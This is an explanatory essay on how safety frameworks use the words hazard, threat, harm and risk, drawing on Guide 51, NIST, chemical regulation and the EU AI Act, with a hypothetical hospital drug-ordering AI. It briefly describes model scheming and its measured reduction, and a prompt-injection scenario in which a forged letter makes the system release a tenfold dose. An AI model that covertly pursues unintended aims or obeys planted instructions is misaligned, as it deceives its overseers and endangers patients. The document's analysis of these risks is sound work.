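# How the words risk, hazard, threat and harm shape AI safety frameworks

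## What do hazard, threat, harm and risk mean?

AI safety frameworks are documents that set out how people should identify and limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. They include the safety policies that developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish for their own most capable models, laws such as the European Union's AI Act, voluntary government frameworks, and technical standards. They all use the words hazard, threat, harm and risk to describe danger. These words come from older fields, mainly safety engineering and computer security, where each has its own meaning. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) notes that writers on AI often use hazard, risk and threat interchangeably.

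### A hospital example

An imaginary hospital uses an AI system to place drug orders. The system reads the patient's record and any letters from other doctors, chooses a drug and a dose, and releases the order to the ward without anyone checking it first.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order medication. The harm is the injury a patient suffers from a wrong dose. The hazard is the system's ability to release orders that no one has checked. It exists from the day the hospital switches the system on, whether or not a wrong dose ever follows. The threat is an intruder who plants false instructions where the system will read them, for example in a forged referral letter. Risk, unlike the other three, is a calculation that combines the likelihood of the injury with its severity.

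Suppose the system places 2,000,000 orders a year and gets one in 100,000 wrong. Most wrong orders do no damage, because the error is small or the patient can tolerate it, but 5% of them injure someone. Then:

2,000,000 orders × 1/100,000 wrong = 20 wrong orders a year

20 wrong orders × 5% = 1 injury a year

Risk also depends on how severe the injury is, which this calculation leaves out. It counts a patient who is drowsy for an afternoon and a patient who dies as one injury a year each, but no hospital would treat the two risks as equal.

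The hospital can lower the figure in several ways, each changing a different part of the sum. For the intruder's row, suppose planted instructions cause 4 of the 20 wrong orders.

| What the hospital does | Orders released unchecked | Wrong orders among them | Share that injure | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000,000 | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Removes the hazard: a pharmacist must release every order | 0 | 0 | – | 0 by this route |
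| Cuts exposure: only half the wards use the system | 1,000,000 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Stops the intruder | 2,000,000 | 16 | 5% | 0.8 |
| Adds a bedside check that catches most dangerous doses | 2,000,000 | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |

Stopping the intruder only lowers the error rate, from one in 100,000 to one in 125,000. The system keeps all its power over orders, and accidental errors continue as before. Removing the hazard sets the first figure in the row to zero, which makes the others zero too.

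The figure of zero holds only if the pharmacist catches all 20 of the wrong orders that the system still drafts each year. If the pharmacist misses one in ten, two get through and the hospital can expect an injury about once in ten years. Engineers call the risk that remains after safeguards are in place the residual risk. Whether the hazard has gone is also debatable. Someone who had described it from the start as "a system that gets doses wrong" would say that it is still there and that the pharmacist is a safeguard against it. The expected number of injuries is the same under either description, but the hospital's claim to have eliminated the hazard depends on how the hazard was described.

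### The safety engineer's definitions

The standard definitions in safety engineering come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies for general and electrical engineering respectively, wrote it for the committees that draft product standards. They confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", without reference to probability. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, property or surroundings. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Guide 51 splits that probability into three elements: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event (an event that can cause harm), and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the hospital's calculation, the 2,000,000 orders are the exposure, the one-in-100,000 error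 is the hazardous event, and the 5% reflects how often patients and staff fail to escape its effects.

Khlaaf applies a version of the same distinction to a language model. The hazard is that the model generates text whose bias harms some groups more than others. The assessor turns this into a risk by adding grades for severity and likelihood, which leave the description of the hazard unchanged. In her example, the severity is "critical" and the likelihood is "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten.

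The meaning of harm has mostly broadened over time. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 limited it to physical injury and damage to health or property. The 1999 wording added damage to the environment but kept the word "physical", and it survives in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary. The 2014 edition dropped "physical", so psychological injury fits the current definition more easily than the old one, although the text does not mention it. The UK's product-safety regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), goes further. In OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* (2021), an internal glossary, harm includes economic loss, disruption to property and even the failure to deliver a benefit, so a hospital system could do harm just by being slow.

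Even the narrow definition of harm doesn't settle which harm an assessor should record. ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, defines harm and risk in the same words as Guide 51, and the Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, points out that harm in this sense usually comes as a series of events that each meet the definition. In the hospital, an overdose of a blood-pressure drug might make a patient faint, the faint might cause a fall, and the fall might break a hip. Each of those is an injury, so the severity that goes into the risk figure depends on which one the assessor writes down.

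The rest of Guide 51 builds on the idea that hazards never go away entirely. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to misunderstand "safe" as "protected from all hazards". They advise committees to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example.

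They also rank the ways of reducing risk. Changing the design comes first, because protection built into the product is likely to keep working. Guards and protective devices come next, because even good ones can fail or people can get round them. Warnings and instructions come last, because users may not follow them. In the hospital, removing the system's power to release orders ranks above the bedside check, which ranks above a memo telling nurses to be careful. The ranking is based on which measures are likely to keep working, so it can disagree with a table of expected injuries. If the pharmacist were tired and missed half the wrong drafts, ten would get through and cause an injury every two years, which is more than with the bedside check alone.

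Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply the guide's scheme to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They consider first how to eliminate a hazard, then how to reduce the risk from whatever cannot be eliminated, and finally who accepts the risk that remains. One of their examples is scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method had cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remainder may be part of the residual risk that the developer accepts. These percentages measure how often the behaviour occurs, and correspond to the hospital's one-in-100,000 figure. Calculating a risk in Guide 51's sense would also require estimates of how often scheming would lead to harm and how severe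 the harm would be.

### The security engineer's definitions

The computer security definitions most often used in the United States come from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September 2012 to replace a version from 2002. They cover more than deliberate damage, although the field has a reputation for starting from somebody who wants to do damage.

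NIST defines a threat as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation, individuals or the nation through an information system, for example by unauthorised access or loss of service. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit. Threat sources include hostile attackers, people who make mistakes, equipment that fails and natural disasters. NIST gives the example of a server going offline, which could result from a deliberate attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. NIST describes risk much as Guide 51 does, as typically a function of the adverse impact and the likelihood that it occurs.

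NIST's wording therefore doesn't quite match the common shorthand that safety deals with failure and security with attack. The difference between failure and attack matters when assessors estimate likelihood. They use historical evidence and other data for errors and breakdowns, but for attackers they typically look at intent, capability and targeting, which means whether the attacker has picked out this organisation. The hospital can count last year's accidental dosing errors and expect a similar number this year. A year without an attack is much weaker evidence about the next, since the intruder may not have noticed the hospital yet.

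Attackers also respond to what the defender does, which NIST call threat shifting. An adversary who meets a safeguard may wait, choose another target, spend more or change method, whereas accidental errors do not adapt. This makes the intruder's row the least reliable in the hospital's table. Its 5% figure comes from accidental errors, many of them trivial, but an intruder who wanted to injure somebody would choose a drug and dose that could do so. NIST do not require assessors to multiply likelihoods. Assessors may instead ignore the chance of an attempt and assume that adversaries will try anything that could work.

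Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two fields by intent, using the example of a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental corruption, the sender attaches a checksum, a number computed from the message. If the receiver computes a different number, the message was corrupted. A checksum would reveal that a digit in the hospital's orders had changed by accident on its way to the ward, but an intruder could alter the dose and compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes as well, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

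Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes another way of distinguishing safety from security from the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety is about what the system does to its surroundings, and security is about what the surroundings do to the system. The distinction matters to Zhao for practical reasons, because Chinese engineers use a single word, *anquan*, for both. A review panel that reads of an "*anquan* problem" may check for failures and never ask for an analysis of attackers. English has two words, and governments sometimes choose between them deliberately. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress national security and criminal misuse.

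Cases like the hospital's involve both directions. One of Zhao's examples of a cyberattack causing a safety accident is a medical device giving the wrong dose. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin et al., 2025) describes how this can happen with AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent carries out an unauthorised and possibly dangerous action. The hospital's system is vulnerable because it cannot reliably tell a doctor's instruction from a sentence in a letter.

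Writers who agree on these points still classify threats differently. For Khlaaf, a threat can count as a type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include the security analysis. Ghosh and colleagues also treat security as part of safety, but they define a threat more narrowly, as an adversary's goal. Lin and colleagues treat safety and security as parallel fields. OPSS defines a threat as any situation that could create or increase risk, which doesn't require an adversary and would include a shortage of nurses. In AI security, "threat" usually means a hostile actor or event that could exploit a weakness, and readers can reasonably assume that sense where a text doesn't define the word. Definitions of risk also vary between documents. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives and doesn't mention harm.

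### Exposure, threat models and incidents

Three further terms recur in AI frameworks. The first, exposure, is the extent to which people or things come into contact with a hazard. In the hospital, patients are exposed through the automated orders they receive. Security engineers also speak of a system's exposure to attackers, and either kind of exposure can change without the other. If the hospital stops feeding outside letters to the system, attackers can no longer reach it with a forged letter, but patients receive as many automated orders as before.

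A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with what means. The hospital's threat model might describe an outsider who can send referral letters and hides an instruction in one. The system reads the letter, follows the instruction and releases ten times the proper dose, which a nurse then gives. NIST have a similar concept, the threat scenario, which is a sequence of events that leads from a threat source to an adverse effect. They recommend it partly because attackers can exploit some weaknesses only after exploiting others, so a list of single weaknesses can miss the danger.

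In AI safety, "threat model" has come to refer less to attackers. Feakins and colleagues observe that AI alignment researchers, who study how to make models pursue the aims people intend, seem to use it for roughly what Guide 51 calls a hazardous event. The danger in such a threat model may be the AI system itself, with no intruder involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that the British government commissioned, keeps closer to the security sense. It recommends threat modelling to identify vulnerabilities and incident reporting to gather evidence, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

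An incident is an event that somebody is supposed to record or report under a framework. Frameworks differ on whether the event must have hurt anyone. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". By that definition, the hospital has one incident a year. If its rules required staff to log every wrong order as an incident, it would have 20, even though the same things happened on the wards.

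### Three questions to ask of each word

The same hospital can thus truthfully report a hazard, a threat, one harm a year or a risk of a certain size. The choice of word may still affect what the hospital does next, and three questions help show whether it does.

The choice of word affects what people measure. An inspector who asks about hazards needs a list of what the system can do, while one who asks about risk needs error and injury rates, which may not exist yet for a new system.

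The choice of word also affects who is held responsible. Talk of a threat draws attention to the intruder and the staff who should have kept him out. Talk of a hazard draws attention to whoever gave the system its power over orders, and talk of residual risk raises the question of who agreed to accept it.

The last question is whether the word lets benefits count. Suppose that before the hospital bought the system, its doctors' prescribing errors injured three patients a year. The system now injures one, so two fewer patients are injured each year. A list of hazards doesn't include that benefit, and neither does risk as Guide 51 defines it, because that definition counts only harm. The benefit can be considered later, when somebody decides whether the risk is tolerable, and OPSS acknowledge that the benefits people get from a product usually influence that decision.

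## What did the choice between hazard and risk change in earlier regulation?

According to Löfstedt's *Risk vs. Hazard* (2012), chemical regulators have argued about hazard and risk since the early 1970s, when many European states were setting up environmental agencies. Under a hazard-based rule, regulators act on the harm a substance can do, whereas under a risk-based rule they act on the harm it would probably do at people's actual level of exposure.

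A hazard-based rule for the hospital's drug-ordering system would forbid any AI system from releasing orders that no one has checked. A risk-based rule might allow unchecked orders as long as they injured no more than one patient a year. The hazard-based rule is easier to enforce, but it would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

Hazard-based and risk-based laws start from the same science. WHO (2016) describes hazard classification as the first step of a risk assessment, which then covers doses, exposure levels and how people are exposed. A hazard-based law lets the regulator stop after the first step. *Comment on Risk versus Hazard* (2017), a reply to Löfstedt, therefore objects to describing the two approaches as different methods of assessment.

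### Processed meat and tobacco

The best-known hazard classification comes from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO). IARC uses "hazard" much as Guide 51 does, for an agent "capable of causing cancer", and sorts agents by the strength of the evidence that they are hazards. Group 1 agents cause cancer in humans, Group 2A agents probably do, and Group 2B agents possibly do. Group 3 is for agents that IARC cannot classify on the available evidence.

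In October 2015 IARC put processed meat, such as ham and sausages, into Group 1, which also contains tobacco smoke and asbestos. The evidence that processed meat causes colorectal cancer was convincing, and that is all the group requires. The effect itself is fairly small. Kurt Straif of IARC told Euronews (2015) that each 50 grams eaten daily raised the rate of colorectal cancer by about 17%. Suppose that 40 in every 1,000 people who eat no processed meat get the disease at some point in their lives. Among people who eat 50 grams a day, the figure would be:

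40 × 1.17 = about 47 in 1,000

That is seven more cases per 1,000 people. Straif's colleague Dana Loomis said that the risk from smoking was about ten times larger than the risk from processed meat.

The word "probably" in Group 2A is also easy to misread. It describes how confident scientists are that an agent can cause cancer, not how likely an exposed person is to get cancer. A Group 2A agent could turn out to be more dangerous than most of Group 1, or harmless.

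IARC contributed to the confusion because its reports carried the word "risks" in their title for decades. IARC (2017) acknowledged that the reports had always been about hazards. It said that naming hazards is worthwhile even when the current risk is very low, because new uses or unforeseen exposures could make the risk much higher. The agency then changed "carcinogenic risks" in the title to "carcinogenic hazards", as its *Preamble* (2019) records.

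The chemical industry has a different complaint. The American Chemistry Council's *The Revised IARC Monographs Preamble Fails to Meet Current Scientific Benchmarks* blames IARC's method for alarmist headlines about shift work and very hot drinks, and says that many of the agents IARC lists pose little or no risk. The council is a trade association with an obvious interest, but it is right that people misread IARC's groups. In September 2026, eleven years after the processed-meat decision, WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* was still explaining that the groups do not measure how likely cancer is.

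### Did the agencies disagree about glyphosate because of the two words?

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller and the active ingredient of the original Roundup. In March 2015 IARC (2015) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", Group 2A. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) finished its own assessment and reported in *Glyphosate* that the chemical was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". In May 2016 a joint WHO and UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) meeting on pesticide residues found it "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk to humans exposed via the diet", in the words of WHO's notice.

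A popular explanation is that both sides were right, because IARC assessed the hazard while the others assessed the risk. A news story in Lincoln Daily News gave this as one reason IARC and EFSA disagreed in 2015.

The distinction between hazard and risk does not explain why EFSA disagreed with IARC, because EFSA also reached a conclusion about hazard. It concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a *hazard*. The same announcement also says that glyphosate is unlikely to pose a carcinogenic "threat", apparently meaning the same thing. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) is an even clearer case, because its committee judges only hazards. *EU hazard classification of glyphosate* (Ryan and Rasenberg, 2023) describes a two-step process in which ECHA assesses a chemical's intrinsic properties and EFSA then combines the result with information about use. In May 2022, without considering exposure,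 ECHA (2022) concluded that glyphosate did not warrant classification as a carcinogen.

The explanation fits the joint meeting better. Its conclusion covers only people who eat food with traces of glyphosate, whereas IARC's human evidence came largely from people who worked with the chemical, such as farmers. The meeting could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice. IARC and the joint meeting could both be right, because a chemical can be capable of causing cancer but present in food in amounts too small to do so.

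Part of the disagreement over the hazard came from the evidence each body used. EFSA considered studies that IARC had not, including unpublished ones from manufacturers, while IARC accepts only evidence that outside scientists can examine. The rest of the disagreement was mostly over how to interpret animal experiments. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions* reports on a workshop that compared the assessments. The participants found that the different mandates for hazard and risk were not among the main reasons for the disagreement.

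One of the mouse studies shows what the scientists disagreed about. Researchers gave glyphosate to three groups of 50 male mice, with a different dose for each group, and gave a fourth group none. Four mice on the highest dose developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, and no mouse in the other groups did. If glyphosate had no effect, the chance that all four tumours would occur in the highest-dose group is about 1 in 280. That chance rises to about 1 in 17 if we compare only the highest-dose group with the undosed group. Scientists usually call a result significant when chance would produce it less than 1 time in 20. The result is therefore significant in a test for a trend across all the doses, but not in a pairwise test, which compares one dosed group with the undosed one.

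According to the workshop report, EFSA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both gave the lack of significant pairwise results as a reason to discount positive trends. Under EPA's own guidelines, significance in either test is enough, and requiring both makes it more likely that a real carcinogen will be missed. The European assessors also discounted the trends because some of the tumours appeared only at very high doses, and similar studies did not find them consistently.

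Whether glyphosate causes cancer is still an open question. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a large study in which rats developed several kinds of cancer, some of them at doses that EU regulators consider safe. Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that ECHA's committee reviewed the study and decided on 8 September 2026 that it did not change the hazard assessment. Two months later the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences released draft reviews that found a positive association between glyphosate-based weedkillers and blood and lymph cancers. Gillam's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (2026) treats the drafts as stronger evidence of danger. Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) points out that the drafts contain no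 new data and that the reviewers could not rule out chance in the human studies. IARC meant something close to this in 2015 when it called the human evidence "limited". These writers are all arguing about the hazard, so replacing the word with "risk" would not settle their dispute.

### Who had to prove what?

The choice between hazard and risk matters more when it has legal consequences. Under the EU's pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, a hazard classification can be enough to block a substance's approval. The Commission may not normally approve an active substance in carcinogen category 1A or 1B, which means it is known or presumed to cause cancer in humans. There is an exception if people's exposure is negligible rather than just low, for example because farmers use the product only in closed systems and almost none of it reaches food.

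The company that wants to sell the pesticide has to supply the studies and show that the pesticide meets the criteria for approval. The company still benefits from some uncertainty, because a substance that scientists only suspect of causing cancer goes into category 2, which does not trigger the carcinogen cut-off. Sufficient evidence of cancer in animals normally puts a substance in category 1B, which does. IARC said it had found such evidence for glyphosate. If ECHA's committee had agreed, the cut-off would have applied, so the European reading of the animal studies probably mattered more to glyphosate's future than any estimate of how much of it people eat. The committee disagreed, and the Commission renewed the approval in 2023 for ten years.

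The United States adopted an even stricter hazard rule in 1958. The Delaney Clause says that no food additive is safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". A similar clause for colourings followed in 1960, and neither mentions the dose. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make an exception for a cosmetic dye called Orange No. 17, whose lifetime cancer risk it put at one in 19 billion at worst. At that risk, if all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had used the dye for life, the chance of even one extra cancer would have been about 1 in 80. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987, in *Public Citizen v. Young*, that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks.

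In January 2025, the FDA withdrew permission to use Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye, in food and swallowed medicines. Campaign groups had petitioned the agency in 2022, citing studies in which male rats on high doses developed cancer. The FDA said that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal process that does not occur in humans, and that the evidence did not support claims of danger to people. But the clause required the agency to withdraw permission once petitioners proved that the dye caused cancer in an animal, even if a manufacturer could prove that it was harmless to humans.

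The history of Red No. 3 suggests that hazard rules do not necessarily work quickly. The FDA had used the same finding to ban the dye from cosmetics in 1990, but it left the dye in food for another 35 years.

The Supreme Court took the opposite approach to benzene, an industrial solvent that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had good evidence that benzene was dangerous at much higher levels but little evidence about 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet.

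In 1980 the Court struck down the new limit in what is usually called the *Benzene* decision. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, relied heavily on the word "safe" in the statute. He reasoned that a safe workplace need not be risk-free, much as ISO/IEC later advised standards committees. Before tightening a limit, OSHA, not the employers, had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk at the existing level. As a rough guide, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly was not significant, while one in a thousand might well be.

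OSHA then estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 per 1,000 at 1 part per million. In 1987 it set the limit at 1 part per million, the same limit it had tried to set nine years earlier. In this case, having to prove a risk changed the evidence for the limit and delayed it, but did not change the limit OSHA chose.

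Who has to prove what can also depend on who is allowed to bring a case. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that federal pesticide law bars state lawsuits over the lack of a cancer warning on Roundup's labels, as CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks* (2026) reports. Users could no longer get a warning by convincing a jury that glyphosate was dangerous. That makes EPA's view of the evidence more important, and EPA is currently reviewing it.

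### Grading hazards: plutonium and pathogens

The rules for carcinogens mostly divide substances into two categories. AI policies have copied or cited two older schemes that have several levels, so precautions can increase with the hazard.

The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories, mainly by how much radioactive material they contain. An accident could have serious effects beyond the site at a Category 1 facility, elsewhere on the site at a Category 2 facility, and only close by at a Category 3 facility. For plutonium-239, the department's 1992 standard started Category 3 at 8.4 grams and Category 2 at 900 grams. The lower figure is based on how much material would have to escape to give someone 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem in a day, twice what an American radiation worker may receive in a year.

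Where a building holds several materials, the operator divides the amount of each by its threshold and adds up the fractions. For plutonium-239, 4.2 grams is half the Category 3 threshold, so a building with that amount enters Category 3 if it also holds half the threshold amount of any other material. Filters and sprinklers do not lower the category, because the calculation assumes that they fail. The calculation also leaves out the likelihood of an accident, so the scheme is a hazard scale in the sense of ISO/IEC Guide 51, even though it is quantitative.

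Biosafety levels set precautions, such as what staff wear, how air flows through the room and who may enter. They run from 1, for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, to 4, for work with viruses such as Ebola. A separate scale of risk groups grades the microbes themselves (by hazard, despite the name), and laboratories use both the group and the planned work to choose a level. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, American guidance put routine testing for the virus at level 2 and growing it in culture at level 3. Quantity matters less for microbes than for plutonium, because a microbe can multiply after it escapes.

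Each scheme depends on knowledge that took a long time to collect. The nuclear categories require material that an operator can weigh and a reliable way to estimate injury from that weight. Those estimates can still change, as when newer dose calculations raised the plutonium threshold from 8.4 to 38.6 grams. Biosafety levels require experience of what a microbe does to people and some confidence that the microbe is labelled correctly.

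Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels, and some have proposed a US hazard scale for AI. It is unclear what such a scale should measure. The closest equivalent to a material's weight is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can count it fairly accurately, but no formula converts it into a number of injuries. A gram of plutonium is also as dangerous now as it was in 1992, whereas better training methods can produce the same AI abilities from less compute.

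Tests of what a model can do are closer to the way biologists grade microbes. But a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Someone with better instructions or extra tools may get more, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a low weight of plutonium. A model is also more like a virus than like plutonium in how easily it multiplies. A nuclear site can stay in Category 3 by limiting what it stores, but anyone who obtains a model's files can run as many copies as their computers can handle.

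A scale that grades only models would give the hospital's model the same grade whether it worked in the ordering system or could only read records, even though it could not release a dose with read-only access. The Department of Energy avoids this problem by grading a facility together with everything in it. The equivalent for AI would be to grade a model together with whatever it is connected to, so one model could have several grades. AI does not yet have anything as dependable as the plutonium thresholds, so the risk groups for microbes, which rely on expert judgement, are probably the more realistic comparison.

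### The case for each design

Supporters of hazard-based rules want to let regulators act before they know how much harm a product is doing. Exposure data take years to collect, often come from the company that sells the product, and go out of date when people find new uses for it. ChemSec, a group that campaigns against toxic chemicals, accepts in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2025) that hazard and risk are linked, but wants hazard to have "centre stage" for the most harmful substances. It favours EU law's generic risk approach, in which regulators restrict a substance because of its hazards and broad assumptions about exposure, without measuring the exposure from each use.

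Orange No. 17 illustrates the obvious objection to hazard-based rules, which is that a rule that ignores dose will sometimes ban substances that hurt nobody. Manufacturers may then replace them with something worse that scientists have studied less. Hazard-based rules don't keep politics out either. Another *Comment on Risk versus Hazard* (2017) describes Löfstedt's study of two chemicals under the EU's hazard-based approach, which found that individual member states' attitudes and economic influence helped determine the outcome. The glyphosate case suggests that a strict cut-off also raises the stakes of classification, since a dispute about mouse tumours can then affect whether farmers are allowed to keep using a weedkiller.

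The main argument for risk-based rules is that they let a regulator match its effort to the size of the danger. It can ignore a one-in-19-billion danger and spend its time on workers who are dying of leukaemia. It can also compare a product with its likely replacement, which a list of hazards doesn't allow.

Justice Marshall gave the best-known reply in his dissent from the benzene decision, arguing that if a regulator must prove a risk is significant before it acts, workers suffer the consequences of whatever scientists don't yet know. OSHA's later figures support him, since they justified the limit it had to abandon in 1980. The argument is stronger for a new technology, because there are no decades of medical records to consult. A regulator faced with a new AI model is in roughly the same position as OSHA in 1978, with some evidence of what the model can do but very little about how often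 it will do it.

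## What do standards bodies and governments mean by AI risk?

Standards and laws on AI usually define risk, unlike the statute in the benzene case, which left Justice Stevens to work out what Congress meant by a "safe" workplace. But they define it in two different ways. ISO's risk management standards define it in terms of whether an organisation will reach its goals, while the EU's AI Act defines it in terms of whether people will come to harm.

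### The definitions side by side

ISO 31000 is a general guide to managing risk for organisations of any kind, and ISO 31073 is its accompanying vocabulary. Both define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, point out that a note in ISO 31073 allows the effect to be negative, positive or both. Suppose a hospital expects its new ordering system to save €1 million a year. Under ISO's definition, the chance of saving only €500,000 is a risk, and so is the chance of saving €2 million.

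Two newer standards apply this idea to AI. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks and, according to Golpayegani and colleagues, relies on the definitions in ISO 31000 and ISO 31073. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, and companies can be certified as meeting them. It shortens the definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty", and that effect can still be good or bad.

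NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It follows ISO 31000 in allowing those consequences to be positive, whereas NIST's 2012 guide for computer security counted only adverse ones. The framework also lists individuals, communities, society and the environment, as well as organisations, among those that can suffer harm.

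The AI Act's definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, repeats the wording of ISO/IEC Guide 51 almost exactly, probably because both deal with product safety. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart".

| Document | Definition of risk | Whose losses count | Can the effect be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
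| ISO 31000 and ISO 31073 | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | The organisation's, through its objectives | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Same as ISO 31000 | Same as ISO 31000 | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "effect of uncertainty" | The organisation's, with a separate assessment of effects on other people | Yes |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | "an event's probability of occurring and the magnitude or degree of the consequences" | People, organisations, society and the environment | Yes |
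| EU AI Act, Article 3(2) | "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" | People, mainly their health, safety and rights | No |

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines 68 terms, but not harm, hazard or threat. Readers have to infer what counts as harm from other parts of the Act. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The definition of "serious incident" adds damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. Harm in the Act is therefore broader than in ISO/IEC Guide 51, even though the two define risk almost identically.

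### How a company can satisfy one definition and fail the other

Consider the company that sells the hospital its drug-ordering system. Its objective is to make a profit of €5 million this year. The system injures one patient a year, and suppose that one injured patient in four sues and wins €200,000. Then the company can expect to pay:

1 injury × 1/4 × €200,000 = €50,000 a year

That is 1% of the profit it hopes for. The bedside check would cut injuries from 1 a year to 0.2, saving the company €40,000 a year in compensation. If the check costs €300,000 a year to run, a manager who looks only at the profit target will leave it out. The manager has then dealt with the risk sensibly by ISO 31000's definition, but the patients face the same risk as before by the Act's definition.

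Insurance widens the gap between the risk to the company and the harm to patients. Once the company has paid a fixed premium, a lawsuit no longer threatens its profit, so the risk to its objective has almost gone, even though the system still injures one patient a year.

Something can also be a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Article 3(2). Suppose the company's biggest risk under ISO 31000 is that a rival will launch a better product in the spring and take €2 million of its sales. This is not a risk under Article 3(2), because losing sales to a competitor does not harm anyone's health, safety or rights.

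Whether this is a fault in ISO 31000 depends on the organisation's objectives. If a company made "injure no patients" an objective, every injury would count. ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 both suggest fairness, privacy and safety as possible objectives, and 42001 also requires an organisation to assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies. A company that applies these provisions thoroughly may do much of what the Act requires. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a product complies with the Act, because the company chooses its own objectives under the standard, while the Act specifies which interests it must protect.

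Golpayegani and colleagues had to deal with this mismatch when they built an ontology to help companies record AI risks consistently. An ontology is a dictionary of concepts and the links between them that software can read. They took most of their risk terms from ISO 31073, but found that its definition of risk was broader than the Act's in that it included good effects. They also found that it concerned effects on the organisation's objectives instead of on people's rights, health and safety.

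Golpayegani and colleagues' solution was to record two kinds of effect. A "consequence" is the direct outcome for an objective, and an "impact" is the effect of that outcome on individuals, groups, society or the environment. One of their test cases was Uber's Real Time ID, which uses facial recognition to verify drivers' identities. If the system wrongly rejects a driver, Uber can usually send another car, but the driver loses work. They report that the system harmed certain demographic groups and led to violations of fundamental rights. An assessment limited to consequences for Uber could easily leave out these harms.

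The database has its own definition of risk, a "state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that has the potential to cause harm. Like ISO's definition, it is based on uncertainty, but it leaves out the good outcomes that ISO includes. This is a sensible compromise for a database, although it has no legal force.

### Where the European standards stand

The AI Act contains only general requirements. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that companies can follow to be presumed to comply with the law. The definition of risk in these standards therefore matters, because if they used ISO 31000's definition, a company might be presumed to comply by protecting its own objectives.

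The Commission seems to have anticipated the problem. In 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for a risk management standard focused on health, safety and fundamental rights. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, has been drafting a separate European standard, prEN 18228, instead of simply relying on ISO/IEC 23894.

Golpayegani and colleagues still regard ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards as strong candidates for harmonisation, and warn that the terms in the European standards may not fully match those in the Act. They also cite an earlier analysis by Soler and colleagues, who were concerned that ISO/IEC documents focus on organisations and miss the effects on individuals.

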